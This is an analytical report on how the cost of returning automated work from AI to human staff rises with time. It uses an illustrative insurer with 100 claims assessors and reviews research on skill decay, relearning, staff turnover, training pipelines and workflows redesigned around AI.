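# Why returning work from AI to people costs more the longer it has been automated

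## What it means to reverse automation, and what the cost consists of

Automation transfers a task from people to machines. Reversing it means that people do the task again, to a standard that customers, managers or regulators accept. Organisations may want this because, for example, a supplier raises its price or a regulator insists on human judgement. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made reversal relevant to more kinds of work, because software now takes over coding, drafting and the assessment of insurance claims, which people stay good at mainly by doing them.

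A common worry is that returning work from AI to people gets more expensive every year. People who no longer do a task lose practice or leave, nobody updates the manuals, and the offices around the task adapt to the AI. If so, an organisation can reverse automation at modest expense only for a limited period, the window of cheap reversal.

In February 2026 the outplacement firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had carried out layoffs in the past year. Two in three employers that had cut jobs because of AI were already rehiring, often within months, according to People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise*. The HR Digest adds that 35.6 percent had refilled more than half of the roles, and that nearly a third said bringing roles back cost more than cutting them had saved. These are self-reports, collected by a firm that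 sells services related to layoffs. Payroll records suggest less rehiring. The analytics company Visier examined 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers rehire about 5.3 percent of the people they lay off, as Axios reported in *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Both findings can be right, because an employer may refill a role with someone new, and Visier counted layoffs of every kind. Neither is much help in estimating what it would cost to return work to people after five or ten years of automation.

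### Defining the reversal cost

Let T be the number of years since people stopped doing the task. The reversal cost R(T) is the least amount of money for which a given organisation can restore a human-run process to a stated standard by a stated deadline, starting from the conditions left after T years of automation. This includes the value of lost output, so retraining time adds to the cost when it reduces output. If no amount of money would be enough to meet the deadline, R(T) is infinite.

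The cost depends partly on who is reversing the automation. A single insurer that wants human claims assessors again can hire them from competitors that still employ them. If every insurer has automated, there are no such competitors, so the cost for the whole industry exceeds the sum of what each firm would pay if it returned alone.

The standard must specify the volume of work as well as its quality. An insurer that doubles its business after automating must decide whether it wants back the office it had or one twice the size. It must also decide between a full return and an emergency fallback, in which a few people keep essential work going while the system is down. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) covers the skill a firm needs for the fallback. Earlier research, going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", treated the loss of that skill as a by-product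 of reliable machines, whereas the 2026 paper treats the loss as something a firm controls. The same is true of a full return, because R(T) depends on what the organisation spent on practice, staff and records while the work was automated, so a figure for R(T) means little without that information. Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this report assumes that the organisation spent nothing.

T is measured from when people stop doing the work, which may be long after the software was bought. If a department hands over its easy cases two years before its hard ones, each group of cases has its own T.

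R(T) excludes the cost of running the human process after it is restored. If assessors cost an insurer more each year than software does, the insurer would pay that difference even if the return itself were free.

### An office of 100 claims assessors

The running example is an insurer with 100 claims assessors, who read accident reports, compare them with the policy and decide what to pay. At year 0 the insurer gives all of this work to an AI system and moves the 100 people to other posts. The rates in the example are illustrative. Unused skill declines at an erosion rate (λA) of 0.3 a year, and with practice it returns at a relearning rate (λH) of 0.5 a year. Ten percent of the remaining former assessors leave the company each year, and the insurer discounts future money at 0.1 a year.

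On these numbers, a former assessor retains 74 percent of the old skill after one year and 22 percent after five. By then, about 59 of the original 100 still work for the company. Experimental findings on real skill loss are a separate matter. To take the work back, the insurer must pay five kinds of cost.

| Component | What the insurer has to do | What extra money can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding skill | Have former assessors and recruits practise on claims under supervision | More trainees and better supervisors; each person still learns at roughly the pace of practice |
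| Replacing staff | Fill the posts of those who left | Trained assessors from other insurers, as long as other insurers still train them |
| Reconstructing records and procedures | Rewrite the claims manual and recover the reasons behind old rulings | Help from consultants and retired staff, but nothing where only one departed colleague knew the reason |
| Undoing redesigned workflows | Change forms, software and neighbouring offices that now assume an instant decision | Most of the job, which is ordinary project spending |
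| Output lost in the transition | Absorb late and wrong decisions while learners work below standard | Cover from the AI system, if it is still available and acceptable |

R(T) is the sum of the five components, with each expense counted only once. For example, training a recruit counts under skill, and finding the recruit counts under staff. The components substitute for one another. A good manual shortens training, and an assessor who stayed can explain a ruling that nobody wrote down. The cheapest way to return the work after two years may therefore be quite different from the cheapest way after ten.

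### What money cannot hurry

Suppose the insurer wants its people back at nine tenths of their old skill. (The usual formula assumes that a learner closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each period, so the learner never fully recovers the old skill.) At a relearning rate of 0.5, a former assessor needs 1.9 years of practice after one year of automation and 4.1 years after five, compared with 4.6 years for a recruit who has never assessed a claim. These are illustrative calculations, not published results, and they probably overstate the time former assessors need, since people tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

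Extra money does little to shorten these times. The insurer can hire 200 recruits instead of 100, and after about 1.4 years, when each has reached half skill, they might clear the old volume of claims, but they would still get the disputed injury claim wrong. Hiring experienced assessors does save time, but only because another employer has already paid for their practice.

The definition includes a deadline because R(T) depends on it. If the insurer must have its own former staff back at nine tenths of their earlier level within two years, it has to decide to reverse the automation within a little over a year of introducing it. After that, R(T) is infinite. With a five-year deadline, R(T) is finite for any T.

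### Costly, impossible or unwanted

People call automation irreversible when they see that nobody reverses it, but there are three possible reasons why nobody does. Returning the work to people may be expensive, so that R(T) is finite but larger than the organisation will pay. It may be impossible in the sense just given, which nearly always means impossible by some date, since people once developed the craft without teachers and could in principle do so again. Or it may be cheap but unwanted, because the machine does the job better or for less.

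Lift operators are the standard example of a lost occupation. The Harvard economist James Bessen examined the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Fox News reports that he found another 32 had disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

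According to The Health Care Blog, which cites the lift engineer Stephen R. Nichols, lift operators had to control speed and direction by hand, bring the car to a careful stop at the floor, and open and close the doors. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time, with buttons in 1892, electronic signal control in 1924 and automatic doors in 1948. The first lift without an operator followed in 1950.

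The cost of a return after three quarters of a century again depends on the standard. A building owner who wants an attendant to greet passengers and press the buttons could have one within weeks, for little more than the cost of advertising the post. An owner who wants a hand-driven lift would have to refit the controls, which is a workflow cost, and then train somebody in a fairly simple skill. Neither sum is large beside the price of the building. The running cost deters owners, because they would pay a salary for every lift and every shift to do something passengers now do for nothing. The length of T has almost nothing to do with either the low cost of the return or the lack of demand for it.

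The case therefore does not support the idea that long automation makes a return prohibitive. It does show that people's preferences can change. Fox News, citing NPR, reports that the automatic lift was invented in 1900 but that Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. Until then, passengers preferred a human operator even though an alternative existed. Bessen's count of one occupation in 270 is also relevant, because where automation takes only some of an occupation's tasks, people with related skills remain at work, which lowers the cost of going back. It is unclear whether AI will follow the same pattern, because his count covers about sixty years of earlier machinery.

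We can tell the cases apart by asking what would happen if the machine became worse or more expensive tomorrow. Lift owners would hire operators. The insurer in year ten might want its assessors back just as much but have no quick way to get them.

### A proof of permanence that assumes return is free

The distinction matters for formal work, where a theorem about "irreversibility" may cover only cases in which reversal is unwanted. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. That cost is the direct cost plus a penalty for risk, which for AI covers unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation.

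Their Corollary 5, "Irreversibility of Automation", adds three conditions: the risk-adjusted cost of AI never rises, the human cost and the organisation's constraints stay fixed, and switching costs are negligible. Under these conditions, if AI is cheaper today, it will be cheaper at every later date, so the organisation never has a reason to return the work to people.

In Banerjee and Singh's model, the cost of reversal, R(T), is zero at every T, so the organisation could restore its human process at no cost at any time. Automation is permanent only because of the assumption that AI never gets worse or more expensive. Banerjee and Singh partly concede this when they write that irreversibility is "not absolute" and could be undone by better human skills, greater AI risk, new regulation or non-negligible switching costs. The last item doesn't belong on the list, because a cost of switching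 back would discourage a return to human work.

A few pages later they nonetheless call AI-driven change "directional and irreversible", and in their advice to managers they present the corollary as a formal account of path dependence, where today's outcome depends on how the organisation got there. The model has no path dependence. The best allocation at any date depends only on which costs are lower at that date, so an organisation that automated ten years ago faces the same choice as one that has never tried. The ten limitations they list do not include switching costs or the decay of human skill.

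The paper's worked example, a professional-services firm of 341 people, shows the effect of leaving out the reversal cost. A junior analyst costs $101,500 a year after the risk adjustment, and the AI system that could replace the analyst costs about $41,000. If new liability rules or a price rise push the AI system's cost above $101,500, the model has the firm return the work to people at once. If reversal also costs $100,000 a post, the firm waits longer. At a discount rate of 0.1, spending $100,000 is worthwhile only if it saves at least $10,000 a year indefinitely, so the AI system has to cost more than $111,500 before the firm returns the work to people. If the reversal cost has grown to $300,000, the threshold is $131,500. (The reversal costs are invented for illustration; the other figures come from the example.) Between $101,500 and the higher threshold, the firm keeps a system it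 would not choose afresh. This path dependence comes from the reversal cost, which Corollary 5 sets to zero.

### Fixed costs and growing costs

Adding a switching cost only partly fixes the problem, because economists usually add a fixed one. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push* (Soumen Banerjee here, Bonny Banerjee in the previous paper), study firms that choose between an automated service and one run by a human team with AI's help. A firm pays a one-time cost to automate, for integration and severance, and another to rebuild its team, for recruitment, training and lost organisational capital. These rebuilding costs closely resemble the components of R(T), but their sum is constant, so a firm that automated last month pays as much to rebuild as one that automated a decade ago.

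A constant reversal cost makes waiting attractive. Firms in this model can reorganise only when an opportunity arises, and a firm that declines one postpones the expense until the next. This saves the interest, a share r/(r+ρ) of the cost, where r is the discount rate and ρ the average number of opportunities a year. With a discount rate of 0.1 and one opportunity a year, the saving is about 9 percent, or $91,000 on a rebuilding cost of $1 million. If the cost rises to $1.2 million during a year's wait, the firm loses about $91,000 by waiting, after discounting. Leaving running costs aside, waiting saves money only while the reversal cost grows more slowly than the discount rate.

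*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who decide whether to work with AI by copying more successful peers. In the model, adopting AI has no switching cost, but leaving it means rebuilding one's own lost skill, "a cost that grows with the duration of AI use". The switching costs familiar to economists usually come from investment in equipment or training. Lambiotte has not calibrated the model to data, so it supports the reasoning that the cost grows, but not any particular size for it.

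Its skill law, which is also used in the claims office example, limits how much retraining time can grow. Skill that decays by a constant fraction each year falls fastest at first, and the total loss cannot exceed the skill a person started with. For the insurer's former assessors, the first year of automation adds 1.9 years to the time needed for retraining, the next four years add 2.2 in total, and all the years after that add only half a year more. If the other components behaved in the same way, R(T) would climb steeply and then level off, and the period in which the insurer could reverse automation at low cost would end while the arrangement still seemed new.

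## How people lose unused skills and how fast they regain them

The claims office uses two rates, an erosion rate for losing skill and a relearning rate for regaining it. Researchers have measured the erosion rate far more often. In a typical experiment, they train people, wait days or months, then test them once to measure how much skill they have lost. To find the relearning rate, they would have to retrain the same people to their old level and count the hours, which few studies do. An employer that wants its assessors back needs both rates, because a former assessor who fails a test might recover within days or need another year.

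### Savings

Relearning something usually takes less time than learning it the first time, and psychologists call the difference savings. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in the 1880s, when he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself memorising them again. If a skill took 100 hours to learn and takes 40 to relearn, the saving is 60 percent. Someone can score close to zero on a test after a long gap and still relearn quickly, so a poor score may exaggerate how much retraining they need.

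One explanation, disuse theory, gives every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it now. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, uses this distinction to separate competence that a person has lost from competence that they still have but cannot currently retrieve. When retrieval strength has faded but storage strength survives, the skill can recover if the person stops relying on the tool early enough.

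In the claims office formula, a former assessor who has fallen to 22 percent of the old skill improves at the same pace as a recruit who has just reached 22 percent. The former assessor's only advantage is the skill that still shows on a test. After five years away, this makes retraining only 11 percent shorter than a recruit's training, and after ten years, 2 percent shorter. If former assessors instead relearned twice as fast as recruits learn, someone who had been away for five years would need about two years of practice instead of four. These figures are illustrative calculations, not published results. The reversal cost therefore depends heavily on how much faster people relearn a skill than learn it, but measurements for professional work after years of disuse are scarce.

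### Two shapes of forgetting

People in the claims office lose skill at a constant yearly rate, λA, so their forgetting is exponential. After T years they keep a share e^(−λA·T) of the skill, and half of it is gone after 2.3 years.

The main alternative is a power law, such as (1 + T)^(−a), under which the fraction lost each year shrinks as the gap grows. Setting a to 0.433 gives the two curves the same value after one year. The table shows how they diverge after that, and how long a former assessor would take to get back to nine tenths of the old skill at a relearning rate of 0.5. All the figures are calculations for the running example.

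| Years without practice | Skill left, exponential | Skill left, power law | Years of retraining, exponential | Years of retraining, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 22% | 46% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | under 1% | 27% | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Under the power law, a former assessor keeps seven times as much skill after ten years as under the other curve, but retraining is only about nine months shorter. Most retraining time is spent on the last stretch towards full skill, which is slow whatever level the person starts from. The choice of curve therefore matters more in an emergency, when someone has to assess claims the next day, than for a full return of the work to people.

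Short studies can't show whether people forget exponentially or along a power law, because the two curves differ by only about two percentage points six months into the gap. Group averages can also mislead. If every assessor forgets exponentially but some forget faster than others, the average flattens over time and can look like a power law, because the fast forgetters have little skill left to lose after a few years. An insurer whose assessors forget at different rates would do well to test them before deciding whom to recall.

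### What retention experiments have measured

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had trained on a task and then not practised it. After excluding 11 outliers, it found that scores fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical ones.

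For gaps of more than a year, the abstract gives the loss as an effect size of 1.4, and the detailed results give about 1.3. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.4 means that the average person did worse after the gap than about 92 percent of people had done straight after training. That is much worse than the paper's description of people performing at "less than 92% of their performance level" before the gap, which sounds like a loss of little more than 8 percent.

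The average loss did not grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.3 after more than a year. People don't recover a skill by waiting, so the studies' use of different tasks presumably explains the lower figure for one to three months. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a forgetting curve but judged the data too skewed.

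The evidence that Arthur and colleagues reviewed also differs from office work. About 88 percent of the results came from laboratories, and many of the original studies stopped training as soon as a participant completed the task once without error. Their breakdown by type of task contains just 15 results for tasks that resemble claims assessment in being cognitive, realistic, open-ended and scored on accuracy. Someone who has assessed claims for ten years has practised far beyond the first error-free attempt. Earlier reviewers regarded such overlearning as the strongest protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found that it had a weak effect, but only 30 of their results included information about it.

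A second meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater decay to longer gaps and heavier cognitive demands. It found that people forget tasks with a fixed sequence and a definite end, such as a pilot's preflight checks, faster than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse but doubted their result, because most of the cognitive tasks in their data were open-ended, which would make open-ended tasks look easier to forget.

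*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest analysis so far, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Both periods are much shorter than the 2.3 years in the claims office, though an experienced assessor may well forget more slowly than someone who has just finished a course.

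If the loss continued at a constant monthly rate, the whole gain would disappear after about 13 months for accuracy and 26 for speed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, similarly estimates that the initial gains disappear completely in one to two and a half years. The decline must level off, since nobody can lose more than they gained, and an employer that automated the work five or ten years ago needs to know where. The analysis also covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so it offers little evidence about judging a disputed claim.

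Retention is hard to measure because every test is also practice. Averaging several attempts understates the loss because people relearn during the test, while using only the first attempt measures the loss but not the recovery. The 2025 analysis therefore recommends measuring retention and relearning separately. There is little evidence on recovery, and some of it is discouraging. Tatel reports that simple refresher exercises often fail to restore soldiers' procedural knowledge for tasks such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher.

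### Pilots kept the hand skills better than the judgement

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because automation took over much of their work while they stayed in the cockpit. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

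*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar split among pilots who had never stopped flying. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automated systems switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Even so, the group's handling of the aircraft was mostly intact.

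The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the older equipment worked. But seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without a mistake. When the experimenters gave them false airspeed readings, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

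Casner and colleagues tested the pilots on a single day, with no earlier measurement of them and no comparison group that had always navigated by hand. The study therefore shows that the pilots were weak at these tasks, but not how much skill they had lost or whether they had ever been good at handling false readings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while they flew made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates let the skill decline. But a pilot who was inattentive on the day would also make more errors without having lost any skill.

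Long experience may protect skills less than one would expect. Krakauer cites research in which airline pilots' manual flying depended far more on how recently they had flown by hand than on their total experience. At the insurer, a veteran who stopped assessing claims five years ago might therefore perform worse than a junior assessor who stopped last month.

### Working with AI is different from not working

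Many people still do the task themselves, with AI assisting them. The best-known field evidence on what happens to their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) observed experienced doctors at several medical centres that had introduced routine AI assistance. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after it. If the whole drop came from the doctors getting worse, they were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026)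 summarises the study and the criticism of it.

Critics pointed out that the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The study also included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for adenomas. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But with so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest decline in those measures. The difference in patients seems the more serious problem, since it could explain the whole drop even if the doctors' skills had not changed.

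Even if the drop is real, an employer can learn little from it about the cost of reversal. The doctors were still examining patients, sometimes without AI, so T as used here had not begun. Comparing two periods also doesn't show how fast the doctors would relearn. After a month without AI, they might have returned to 28 percent or stayed at 22.

Randomised experiments can rule out differences between patients or participants, but those on AI have mostly been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants solved a series of problems with an AI assistant available, and others worked alone. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which they could skip.

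| Task | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by those who worked alone | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by those who worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of 163 people from the group that worked alone and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test taken before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference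 in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The gap came from differences in practice and willingness, not from lost skill. Adults learn fractions at school, and fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't undo that. The people who worked alone had just practised on 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, so they got much less practice. They did worse than those who asked for hints or ignored the assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so this comparison is not randomised. Willingness also explains some of the gap, because nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and people who have just been getting instant solutions may see little reason to struggle with the next problem.

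Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only brief exposure and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also warn that the cumulative effects of daily use may be "difficult to reverse" if their findings hold over longer periods. But they didn't try to reverse the effect, and ten more problems without AI might have closed the gap. Their experiments are better evidence about trainees. If an insurer's recruits let AI assess their first thousand claims, they miss the practice that would have taught them the job.

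### Tools that did not weaken their users

The strongest contrary evidence comes from calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which cover 79 and 54 classroom studies. Pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetical operations and at solving problems, so handing part of a task to a machine does not always erode skill at the rest. However, these pupils were still in mathematics lessons with a teacher. The result applies to an assessor who uses AI to check figures and still decides the claim, but much less to one who has stopped reading claims.

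Margondai and colleagues also report a review of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. However, healthier people may simply use more technology, and general cognitive health is different from a particular professional skill. By contrast, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) followed users of satellite navigation for three years and found that spatial memory declined most steeply in the heaviest users. According to Krakauer, these people had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it less likely that poor navigators simply relied more on the device. The study was still observational, and nobody took the devices away to see whether the skill returned.

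Some skills last. Adults who learned arithmetic as children can often still calculate by hand decades after they started using a calculator, and the airline pilots could still fly by hand with little recent practice. In medicine, Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that people retained a complex procedure for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. Yet Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in it. It is safest for an employer to assume that skills fade at very different rates across the parts of a job, and that it should look first at the parts that involve diagnosis and judgement.

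### Former experts and newcomers

A person who has lost a skill and a person who never had it can get the same score, but retention studies normally leave out the second. Arthur and colleagues mention an experiment by Bahrick (1979) in which participants with and without previous training in the material reached the same level by the end of a new course. Those with previous training retained more of it later. This suggests that a former assessor who retrains to nine tenths of the old skill may also keep it longer than a recruit who reaches the same level for the first time.

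Krakauer compares two people who own the same calculator. One learned arithmetic before getting it and can still work without it, while the other got the calculator first and never learns to. Krakauer derives this from a mathematical model, not from observation. The model describes a person's competence with a single number, so it cannot represent savings (the faster relearning of a skill once known), even though Krakauer discusses the idea behind them. If an expert falls to a novice's level and relies on the tool as much as the novice does, the model predicts the same future competence for both.

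In medicine, Ke and colleagues (2026) use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who fail to develop a skill because AI does the work. Years after an insurer automates assessment, it will have both former assessors and newer employees who never learned the job. The former assessors may need only a refresher, but the newer employees need a full apprenticeship and someone to teach them.

The insurer could measure the difference at modest cost. Each year it could ask ten former assessors and ten recruits to practise on old claims until they matched the decisions of a working expert, and record how many hours each group took. The ratio of the two times would show how much practice the former assessors' experience saves them, and the yearly results would show how quickly that saving disappears.

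## How organisations lose staff, records and workable procedures

The insurer could lose the ability to run a claims office without AI even if none of its 100 former assessors forgot how to assess a claim. Some of them would leave each year. The insurer would stop training recruits, because it would have no claims for them to practise on. After several changes of policy wording, the claims manual would describe products the company no longer sold. If the business also doubled, even all 100 former assessors could handle only half the claims.

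Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's productive knowledge, for example when experts leave or a manual goes out of date. Business growth also raises the cost of returning work to people, even though it destroys no knowledge.

### What factories forget

Researchers have mostly studied organisational forgetting in factories, where they can count the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. Those hours usually fall as a factory builds more, a pattern known as the learning curve. The simplest version of the curve relates those hours to the total number of units the factory has ever built. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace that total with a stock of experience, which keeps a fixed fraction of its value from month to month and grows with each month's output. They then find the fraction that best fits the recorded hours. A fraction of 1 means no experience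 is lost, while at 0.9 a ship built a year ago adds only 28 percent as much to the yard's experience as one built today.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) fitted such a model to the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its experience from one month to the next, so a yard that stopped building would keep only 3 percent after a year. Benkard (2000) found much slower forgetting in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, with about 61 percent of experience surviving each year.

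To see what these estimates mean for costs, suppose that each doubling of experience cuts labour hours by a fifth. A factory that kept 3 percent of its experience would need about three times as many hours for its next unit, while one that kept 61 percent would need about 17 percent more. (This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.)

The shipbuilding estimate is now in serious doubt. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built new data from original records at the US National Archives and controlled for changes in the mix of ships. He estimated much lower rates of forgetting than earlier work had, rates that "may well be zero". His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found that including data on capital investment changed the estimates of learning, and that the yards achieved part of their productivity gain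 by reducing quality. The yards may therefore have learned less than their labour hours suggest, which would have left them less to forget.

The aircraft estimate is open to a different doubt, because the extra hours may come from disrupted work rather than forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, questioned whether people really forget when an assembly line slows down, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A manufacturer that lays off a third of its workers has to move many of the others to stations they don't know, so the hours per aircraft rise even if nobody has forgotten anything.

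All of these factories were still producing, so T was zero. The studies measure how much productivity falls when output slows or changes. They don't cover factories that shut, which are a closer comparison for an office that has handed over all its claims.

### The turnover clock

Turnover is easier to predict than forgetting, because employers know how many people leave each year. If 100 former assessors leave at a steady rate q, the number still employed after T years is 100 × e^(−qT), and it falls to K after ln(100/K)/q years. The number falls to ten after about 23 years if q is 10 percent a year, and after about nine years if q is 25 percent.

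| Share leaving each year | Years until 50 remain | Years until 25 remain | Years until 10 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 28 | 46 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| 25% | 3 | 6 | 9 |

These calculations for the running example assume that departures are spread evenly over the year, which leaves 61 assessors after five years. The earlier figure of 59 counted departures once a year. Starting with more assessors does not delay the decline for long. If 10 percent leave each year, an insurer that starts with 200 assessors falls to ten only seven years later than one that starts with 100.

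Turnover does little harm in an ordinary office because recruits replace the people who leave, but after automation nobody replaces them. At first, each departure makes returning the work to people more expensive by only the cost of one more recruit. The cost jumps when too few people remain to teach the recruits.

Suppose the old office had 100 assessors, and each former assessor can supervise nine recruits at a time. If ten former assessors remain, they can train 90 recruits together in 4.6 years. If only five remain, they can train 45 recruits, and the other 50 must wait until that group has finished, so training takes 9.2 years. The former assessors also have to relearn the job before they can teach it, which takes up to 4.6 years after such a long gap. The whole return therefore takes about nine years with ten former assessors and about 14 with five. With a deadline of ten years, R(T)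 is finite while ten remain and infinite once fewer do, unless the insurer can hire experienced assessors from elsewhere.

The jump would probably be less abrupt in a real office, since nine teachers could take ten recruits each and teach them slightly less well. People can also learn without teachers, as Jeremy McEntire argued in correspondence about Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper on how firms form and lose senior staff. He said that expertise existed before there were teachers, and that people without instruction go back to learning from the consequences of their decisions. That works well if the consequences arrive quickly, but an assessor who underpays an injury claim may not find out until the claimant's lawyer writes two years later.

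Retirement and voluntary departures could remove the last people able to teach the work sooner than the formula suggests. Someone who was 45 when the insurer automated would be 68 by year 23, so the last teachers could retire well before then. The best teachers may also leave first. Catrinescu predicts that a firm that shrinks through voluntary departures will lose its ability to train people sooner than a firm that chooses whom to let go, because the senior staff who can most easily find other jobs are disproportionately those who can train others. As far as Catrinescu knows, nobody has tested this.

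### The training pipeline

Many professions train their experts by starting them on easy work. A new insurance assessor begins with claims for broken windscreens and reaches disputed injuries years later. If AI handles the windscreen claims, the insurer may stop producing new experts while its existing ones are still at work and the office seems to be running normally.

Catrinescu simulates a firm in which juniors do routine work and seniors do work that needs judgement. Juniors become seniors only by practising, without AI, on tasks that AI can't do reliably. A "pipeline index" compares the amount of this practice with its level in November 2022. In the main scenario, by 2035 the firm has 96 percent as many juniors as before, they do 43 percent of their work without AI, and the share of tasks that AI does not cover has fallen to 87 percent of its earlier level. Multiplying these gives an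 index of 0.36, so the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the old rate.

Most of that decline comes from juniors handing their work to AI, and little from a shortage of difficult tasks. A firm could therefore slow the decline by changing how juniors work, even if it could not control how fast AI improved. In the scenario with more autonomous AI, juniors delegate everything and the index falls to zero.

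In Catrinescu's model, the average junior also takes longer to become a senior, with the time rising from 4.9 years in 2022 to 9.0 in 2035. The model uses the same kind of learning formula as the one for the claims office, with a slower rate of 0.2 a year. The increase comes entirely from a fall in the juniors' average skill, from 73 to 39 percent of the full level. The formula leaves out how many seniors remain to teach, so a shortage of teachers would add to the nine years. Because the parameters are largely assumptions, the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

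Hiring data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Catrinescu cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. An employer in that position still has experienced staff who can teach the work but is running short of junior staff to learn it, and it may not notice the problem until the experienced staff retire.

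The European Central Bank, however, attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to the economic cycle. IBM has announced that it will triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its supply of senior staff. The pipeline index also depends on how much the remaining juniors practise without AI, which payroll records can't measure.

### Workflows and volumes that assume AI

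When an insurer gives its claims to AI, other departments adapt too. If the AI decides a claim in seconds, the marketing department can promise same-day payment. The IT department removes the screens on which assessors compared reports with policies. The insurer no longer asks for a written account of the accident on its online form, because the AI works from photographs. Each change is sensible at the time, and none involves any loss of skill. To return the work to people, the insurer would have to rebuild the screens, ask customers for written accounts again, and either withdraw the promise of same-day payment or pay assessors to work at night.

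This part of the cost of returning work to people rises with each redesign rather than steadily over time. An insurer that automated ten years ago and kept its forms unchanged could return the work more cheaply than one that rebuilt everything in the first year.

Growth in volume is harder to deal with. An insurer that can decide claims cheaply may sell policies it would once have avoided, such as cover for minor damage to phones. If the number of claims doubles every ten years, returning all the work to people after ten years would require 200 assessors, and only 37 of the original 100 would still be there. The insurer could instead return to its old volume by turning customers away, but the lost business would be part of the reversal cost.

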